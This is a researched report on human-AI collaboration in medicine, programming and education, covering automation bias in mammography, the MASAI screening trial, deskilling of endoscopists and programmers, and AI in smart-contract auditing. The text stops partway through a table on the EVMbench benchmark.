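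A large gain in accuracy can also come with misplaced confidence. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 76 doctors diagnosed rare diseases using either an internet search or a search plus a specialised model called RaDaR. Doctors with RaDaR were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. But when they were wrong, doctors with RaDaR reported high confidence in 65.9% of cases, compared with 27.1% for those without it. A doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to ask a colleague or order another test, so some of the remaining errors may last longer.

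Reviews of the medical evidence show more mixed results than the table. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies published by June 2025. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, language models raised clinicians' scores by about five percentage points on average, but the predicted range for a new study was from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Where studies also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always beat it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' pooled analysis of 52 health-care studies, which likewise found that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In that analysis, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when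 one handed over to the other.

### Lay participants and artificial tasks

A common objection to the 2024 meta-analysis is that it provides little evidence about experts. Many of its participants were crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. They may have had no training in the task and little reason to care about the answer. An experienced professional might know much better when to overrule a machine.

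The data give this objection little support. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the pairs scored 0.23 below the better partner both in experiments on experts and in experiments on non-experts. Crowdworkers did somewhat worse than other participants (−0.29 against −0.14), but the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors in the later trials were answering questions in their own field, and they also failed to beat the AI.

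The complaint that the tasks were artificial is harder to answer. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and left out most of the rest. Much of a doctor's skill lies in that earlier work, so a test that skips it favours the AI. Bentegeac and colleagues say that written cases alone cannot justify replacing doctors. They also cite a 2026 review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, in which the models beat the human comparison group in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. If an AI's accuracy drops from 95% in a written test to 80% in a clinic, it gives four right answers for every wrong one instead of 19, and a reviewer who would have made results worse in the test could improve them in the clinic.

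Few experiments have measured the scores of people, AI and the two together under realistic conditions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to those conditions than the written cases, because the doctors had AI help during a simulated consultation. Assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24 in the doctors' favour, with an interval from 0.45 to 3.44, so they could have been considerably better or worse than the AI.

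Experiments may also underrate people by giving them no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 370 comparisons from the 2024 pool and concluded that pairs may do better when people both find out whether their decisions were right and see the AI's explanations. Someone who uses the same tool for a year could learn where it fails, which a participant in a half-hour session cannot. But to learn this, they have to find out how their decisions turned out, and a doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it.

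## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

In breast screening, unlike in much of medicine, doctors' mistakes tend to be discovered. Cancer registries record tumours diagnosed after a clear result, so researchers can count the cancers a screening programme missed.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each one and call the woman back for more tests if it looks suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Researchers have tried showing radiologists the AI's assessment while they judge each image, and having the AI sort the images first so that radiologists spend more of their time on the images it rates as higher risk.

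### With an answer already on the screen

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising findings in breast images. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

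| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. Even they got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions alone were right for 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would get about 62% of the 40 images right and very experienced readers about 71%, so only the very experienced group would do as well as the suggestions they were meant to check.

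These figures compare how radiologists read mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and when it was wrong, not how they read with and without AI. A real product would also be wrong less often, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS screening programme read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. In 14 cases, the AI had failed to mark a cancer. The readers' median detection rate on those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

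However, readers did better with AI when it raised false alarms. In another 14 cases, the AI marked something in a healthy breast, and the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The scores attached to the marks may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI, perhaps because they found such low scores reassuring. Everyone read without AI first, so familiarity with the images could also have helped, though that would not explain why they missed more cancers.

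Seeing an answer first changes how people look for evidence. Someone reading an unmarked mammogram has to search all of it, because a tumour could be anywhere. A mark gives them a place to check, and the absence of marks suggests that there is nothing to find. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment with 12 radiologists and 150 examinations. Readers with AI spent longer on the areas that contained lesions and were more accurate overall. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* adds that they spent less time on the rest of the breast. This shift in attention is useful if the marks are in the right places.

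Taib and colleagues also tracked their readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This is consistent with readers searching less, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and judged it harmless because the AI had not flagged it.

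Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms than against missed findings. Unlike a missed finding, a false alarm directs the expert to something they can examine and reject. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans, false AI alarms reduced the share of readings rated unremarkable from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers, but the share stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

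The harm from this bias depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors in their test, in which the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Suppose instead that an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and that readers' detection rate on those 10 falls by the same 32 percentage points. Readers would miss about three more cancers, but a gain of four percentage points in their detection rate on the other 90 would more than make up for that. AI could therefore still help in a real programme, despite the laboratory results.

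### Sorting the images first

The MASAI trial tested such a programme in southwest Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how 105,934 women attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022, and a computer randomly assigned their mammograms to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The other group's mammograms went through these steps:

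1. An AI system called Transpara gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was 9 or below, and two read it if the score was 10. Only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden at first, and the radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their reading.
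4. The radiologists then cleared the woman, recalled her for tests or took a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

The radiologists knew which group they were reading, so before each session they rolled a die to decide which group to take.

Researchers then had to follow up the women to find out whether the AI group's readers had missed more cancers. The important figure is the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

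| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group's readers found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 12% lower than in the control group. If low scores had made lone readers careless, the cancers they missed should have raised this rate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction, but it rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit.

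The benefit to patients is less certain than the saving in work. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises with every extra cancer found, even one that would never have made the woman ill. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 might have turned up at the next screening, when some would have been harder to treat, but others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most associated with overtreatment. Among invasive cancers, however, the number of lowest-grade cancers increased the most, from 67 to 100.

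The radiologists also often overruled the AI. They were told to recall women with the highest scores, about 1% of the group, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled in total, and probably many false alarms. This is good evidence that the radiologists were exercising judgement, though some of the women they did not recall may have had cancer.

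### Why sorting can work better than sharing every decision

A second reader is useful only when the first has missed a cancer. Suppose 70 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the AI places 50 of their mammograms among the 700 riskiest and the other 20 among the remaining 9,300. If the first reader misses one cancer in five, they miss ten in the risky group and four in the rest. A perfect second reader would then find one missed cancer per 70 readings in the risky group, but only one per 2,325 in the rest. The AI can therefore save work without diagnosing anyone correctly, as long as it puts most of the cancers in the smaller group.

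When a radiologist and an AI judge every image together, the radiologist has to decide each time whether the AI is right, which the readers in Dratsch's experiment did badly. Sorting the images settles part of that question in advance.

MASAI didn't separate the two approaches completely, since its readers saw the risk score before they looked at the image. The researchers chose this order to create a "beneficial bias", in which readers would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. A risk score gives readers a reason to look carefully without showing them what they will find or where. Readers didn't see the specific marks, which might have narrowed their search, until later.

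The trial tested the sorting, scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Radiologists with AI did better than pairs of radiologists without it, but no group used the AI alone, so we don't know whether they also did better than the AI alone would have.

Radiologists may also find more cancers when they read every image with AI support. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists read every image this way. On mammograms, they found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier records. But recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%, and the number of readings didn't fall. The case for using AI to sort images is stronger because sorting both improved detection and saved labour.

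### When the AI should decide and when it should pass the case on

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how to divide cases between radiologists and AI in an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the AI was confident but worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' performance.

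The researchers describe how radiologists combined the evidence with a model that works in odds:

log(final odds) = b × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that they don't already have. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (b was smaller than d). They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

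For example, suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of disease, sees a shadow and raises the odds to four to one. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, also puts the odds at four to one. If neither has any other evidence, the odds are still four to one, or 80%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence multiplies the two and gets 16 to one, or 94%. Agarwal and colleagues show that radiologists whose only mistake is to give the AI too little weight still benefit from its help, whereas those who count the same evidence twice can do worse than if they had not seen the prediction.

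They then asked who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction. The options were the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with AI, and the best choice was the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost of a missed diagnosis × expected errors + cost of the radiologist's time

The calculation of expected errors treats each false alarm as a fraction of a missed diagnosis. It implies that either the AI or the radiologist should decide most cases alone, and that they should rarely decide together. A confident AI can save the radiologist's time by deciding alone. When the AI is uncertain, it may be better to give the radiologist the case without the AI's prediction, because uncertain predictions made the radiologists' decisions worse. If radiologists could learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own readings correctly, many more cases would be best decided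 by the radiologist with AI.

These results come from an algorithm published in 2019. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test. The exact division of cases would probably differ with a current model.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines what happens as the AI improves. A person who combines the evidence correctly always adds something. If the person double counts evidence, the AI does better alone once it is good enough, and if the two rely on largely the same information, that happens as soon as the AI is better than the person. The radiologist's lasting advantage would then be information the AI lacks, which in Agarwal's experiment was the clinical history. Privacy law and logistics make clinical histories hard to obtain for training, but the advantage could disappear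 if hospitals found a way to supply them.

### Replacing one of the readers

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram. Other researchers have tested AI as a replacement for a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study of 2023 didn't see the AI's result during their first reading, so it couldn't sway them. Images that the AI scored above a threshold went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged them. AuntMinnie reported that one radiologist plus AI did as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives, and that AI alone also did as well as two. These results count against the claim that AI can't replace expert judgement in reading images, although radiologists at the meetings still had a say in whom to recall.

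In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), British researchers replaced the second reader with AI on past mammograms from 50,000 women. Twenty-two readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. After arbitration, one reader plus AI was no worse than two readers, within a margin of 5%, at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women. The study was retrospective, so its results did not affect the women's care.

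England is now trying this on a much larger scale in the EDITH trial. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that researchers would assess mammograms at 30 sites. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) reports that the trial will enrol 700,000 women and test whether software can replace the second reader. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

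AI can also select women for further screening after radiologists have cleared their mammograms. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, researchers randomly offered an MRI scan to some of the women whose mammograms were clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that AI was used to ration the scans because MRI is too expensive to offer everyone. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reported in December that "early detection failure" was over five times less common among the women who had the scan. Both groups had high AI scores, so the trial shows that MRI helped the women the AI selected, but it doesn't show whether AI selects women better than other methods would.

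### One region and experienced readers

MASAI covered four sites in one part of Sweden, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Its radiologists recalled about 2% of women, a low rate by international standards. In a programme that recalls three times as many, radiologists might respond differently to a high AI score, and the number of false alarms might not stay the same.

The trial's 16 readers were also already skilled. All but two had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. The increase in cancers detected was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest this difference could reflect the radiologists getting better at using the AI, since they saw the test results of women they recalled.

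A newcomer who starts with AI would get less practice at reading without it. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, quoted in AuntMinnie's report on the Taib study, calls for particular care in training young radiologists. MASAI's readers were already experienced, and they also kept in practice because the die assigned them to read without AI in about half of their sessions. Routine use would not guarantee that practice.

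## Whether skills fade: endoscopists and programmers

Without regular unaided practice, which MASAI's radiologists had, people who use a tool for long enough might lose a skill, and newcomers might never acquire it. People might also keep the skill but make less effort because the tool is on, which could explain some of the tumours that readers missed when the AI had not marked them.

The difference matters because someone who has stopped trying can start again at once, while someone who has lost a skill needs retraining and someone who never developed it needs training from the beginning. Slackening differs from deskilling but can produce the same drop in performance, and many studies provide no way to tell which one occurred.

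### Colonoscopies without AI in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems analyse the live video and mark anything that looks like a growth.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did many procedures unaided. They compared unaided procedures from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first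 100 colonoscopies after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

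### What else changed that winter

The fall could have had other causes, including changes in the patients. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which alone should have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point, because adenomas were more common in men. The patients were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so the groups may have differed in ways nobody could adjust for.

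Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find, though the doctors were not necessarily busier, since this work replaced screening.

The results with the AI on support this suspicion. In the same months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients they examined with AI, down from 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues cite pooled trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If it helped by anything like that much in Poland, something else was lowering detection both with and without AI. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully whether or not they were using AI. The drop is also small enough to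 be due to chance.

Chance probably explains some of the fall too. The fall was steepest where detection had been highest, including at one centre that dropped 12 percentage points from 39.7%, and unusually high rates tend to come down at the next measurement even if nothing has changed. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 procedures, but these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

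Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary drift over time can't explain the result, because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument counts against deskilling, since someone with 27 years of practice is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. They might well get used to the AI marking growths for them, and search less thoroughly when it is off. If the fall was real, a habit of relying on the AI seems a more likely cause than a lost skill.

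There is some direct evidence of such habits. A letter by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when AI was on. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a 2026 conference abstract, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. A lost skill would not return overnight, so the doctors had more likely stopped responding to the alerts.

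### Norwegian doctors after the AI had gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori et al., June 2026) reports a trial better suited to detecting lasting loss of skill. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which an endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

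| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed clearly from its starting level. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their odds before the AI was introduced (0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a lasting effect as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the Polish estimate was imprecise.

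Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. An effect that wears off after the AI is removed could therefore explain both results. Or the Norwegian measure may have missed the loss because it excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". But over three years, doctors might have improved through experience alone.

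The trial provides less evidence about whether AI stops newcomers from learning. The inexperienced doctors' scores stayed level, though their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, and one might expect them to have improved with that much extra practice. AI may have prevented some learning, but the trial had no group trained without AI for comparison. The only direct comparison, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), is small but encouraging. It followed six endoscopists, and those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies.

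### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The best evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill comes from a randomised experiment with programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

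Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. In the paper, the gap is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the lower quiz scores are somewhat more credible because they go against its commercial interest.

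The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Some of these errors came directly from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught programmers what the quiz later tested, and those using AI missed much of that learning.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups by how they had used it.

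| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
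| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Half of these people scored about as well as those without AI, or better, and the other half scored under 40%. People who asked only about concepts finished almost as quickly as those who handed over everything. The 86% score comes from only two people, and because people chose their own approach, the table can't show whether the approach caused the scores. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better prepared, and would perhaps have done well anyway.

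Participants also took the quiz immediately after working for at most 35 minutes with Trio, a library none of them needed for their job. A programmer who uses Trio every day might catch up within weeks. But newer agents that write and test code by themselves leave even less for the user to work out, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more than a chat assistant does.

### A tutor that gives hints

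In a larger trial with schoolchildren, researchers changed the tool as well as testing it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, and published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only books and notes, and some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutor version with instructions to give hints and never the answer. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimated effects from which these scores follow:

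| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor with hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by nearly half but lowered exam scores by a sixth. Pupils most often asked it "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent the same message, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But wrong answers don't seem to explain the lower exam scores, because the chatbot's most common mistake, faulty reasoning, made no clear difference to scores on the matching exam question. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking that practice was for.

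The tutor removed nearly all of the harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those with a textbook, despite having more than doubled their practice scores. They believed they had done better, and pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had done worse. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were more aware of the problem. Those who used AI rated their own learning lower, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy.

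### When it matters that a skill has gone

Reviewers need skill to correct an AI's mistakes, but they use that skill less when the AI does the work. Suppose an AI gets 80 answers out of 100 right, and a reviewer wrongly changes eight of those and corrects ten of the 20 wrong ones. Together they get 82 right, two more than the AI alone. If the reviewer gets out of practice and corrects only seven, the total falls to 79, one fewer than the AI alone. The firm would have little reason to notice, since the drop is small and the reviewer still approves and rejects answers as before.

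The problem is worse for newcomers because they have no earlier competence to fall back on. A programmer who learned Trio by handing the work to AI would later review AI-written Trio code while being weakest at the skill a reviewer needs, which is telling when code is broken.

van de Sande and colleagues object that some of this is progress. They call it "skill reallocation": if the AI reliably spots growths, endoscopists can spend less attention on each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. They compare AI to calculators and autopilot. Calculators are a good example, because they almost never get the arithmetic wrong. Autopilot is a poor one, since Bastani and colleagues cite advice from American regulators that pilots should use it less to keep up their skills.

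Where people need a skill only when the tool is unavailable, we can work out how much loss is tolerable. Let *B* be the detection rate before AI, *A* the rate with AI, *E* the reduced rate of doctors who have come to rely on it and must work without it, and *u* the share of procedures without AI. Patients are better off overall if

(1 − u)A + uE > B

which rearranges to

u < (A − B) / (A − E)

Suppose AI adds 8.1 points to the old detection rate, as in the pooled trials, and unaided detection falls by six, as in Poland. AI then improves overall detection unless it is unavailable for more than 57% of procedures. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group may have been using it on other days and searching less carefully without it. If this had already lowered their detection rate by the full six points, AI would add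 only 2.1 points to the old rate, and the 57% limit would fall to 26%. Even then, a hospital whose system fails for a few days a year would have a clearly higher overall detection rate than before AI.

An American trial largely avoids this problem because the doctors in its comparison group worked in different hospitals from those given AI devices. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that researchers supplied the devices to 42 randomly selected veterans' hospitals and compared them with 97 others. AI still increased detection across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, so weakened comparison groups do not fully explain its benefit.

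The formula deals with a missing tool, and the argument is much weaker when the tool is present but wrong. A skill is safe to lose if the work can wait when the tool is down, and if the tool's errors are either very rare or caught by something else. Memory for the exact syntax of a programming language is probably safe to lose. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search easily corrects syntax errors. The ability to find faults is not safe to lose while a person remains responsible for catching them.

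Finding growths in the bowel falls somewhere in between. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. A doctor who gets worse at finding tiny adenomas may therefore do little harm. But the review also found that AI's benefits were smaller or inconsistent for serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, so doctors still need to find those themselves.

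### Practice without AI, hints and unaided tests

Both letters about the Polish study recommend regular work with the AI switched off, but neither tests the idea, and the study itself does not clearly support it. The doctors worked without the AI on some days of the trial, and did 47% of their procedures without it in the months when detection fell. If the fall was real, alternating days did not prevent it. MASAI's readers also alternated, but nobody measured whether that preserved their unaided skill.

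Longer breaks from AI may work better, since the Norwegians showed no loss of skill once the AI had gone, but they may never have lost any. To find out, researchers would have to assign doctors at random to different amounts of work without AI and give them all the same unaided test. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions.

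Replacing answers with hints has better support, because Bastani's trial compared the two directly. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* also found that 274 people learning mathematics improved more with AI-written help than with none, so AI assistance does not inevitably prevent learning. But hints suit training better than daily work. Teachers had given Bastani's tutor the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes, whereas an employee usually asks an AI for help because nobody has the solution yet. An employee with a deadline can also switch to a tool that gives the answer.

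Testing people without AI can reveal a loss of skill that they and their employer have not noticed, though it doesn't preserve the skill. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. This is hard to do for an individual doctor, because detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with the usual statistical standards would take about 800 unaided procedures before and 800 after, and the Polish doctors averaged about 42 and 34. A test using a fixed set of recorded examinations with known answers would need far fewer cases, because every recording could contain something to find.

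Comparisons between aided and unaided work can also mislead. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments with AI than in supervised exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes. A fair comparison would require two tests that differ only in the use of AI, with supervision during the unaided one. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next, about a quarter still did despite explicit warnings.

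## Auditing smart contracts with AI

When programmers learned a new library with AI, the skill that suffered most was finding faults in code, which is the skill smart-contract auditors sell. A team that has written a program to hold other people's money pays a security firm to read the code before launch. The auditors list the bugs they find, rate how much damage each could do, and judge whether the program is ready to deploy. They have to do this before launch because the owners of a running contract often can't repair it. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 past attacks, and only 153 of them hit contracts whose owners could replace the code. Even a perfect audit can't prevent every theft, since some of the largest needed no contract bug.

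### One bug or all of them

Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* compares audits with bug bounties, the rewards that projects offer to anyone who reports a flaw. A bounty hunter needs to find just one serious bug, in any project, while an auditor has to find as many as possible in a single project. Attackers are in the same position as bounty hunters. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) quotes Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, who called coding agents "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities" and complained that defenders must fix every bug while attackers need only one.

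Suppose a contract has *k* serious bugs and a reviewer has the same chance *d* of finding each, independently of the others. Then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − d)^k

chance of finding all = d^k

With five bugs and an 80% chance of finding each, the reviewer is almost certain to find at least one but has only a 33% chance of finding all five. To have a 90% chance of finding all five, they would need a 98% chance of finding each. An AI can therefore be very good at finding individual bugs and still be a poor auditor, because it is likely to miss at least one.

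A second reviewer can also contribute more to an audit than to most of the tasks in the pooled experiments on human–AI pairs. In those experiments, each pair usually had to give one answer per case, so a person could replace the AI's right answer with a wrong one. An auditor and an AI can combine their lists of bugs. The auditor makes the AI's list worse only by dismissing a real bug as a false alarm, though they may also find fewer bugs themselves if they read the AI's list first.

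### EVMbench and its critics

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a benchmark that the company had built with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. Its flaws come from 40 past audits, mostly public competitions in which independent auditors race to find bugs. OpenAI's announcement counts 117 flaws, but later studies use 120. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the first top scores on the three tasks:

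| Task | What the agent has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
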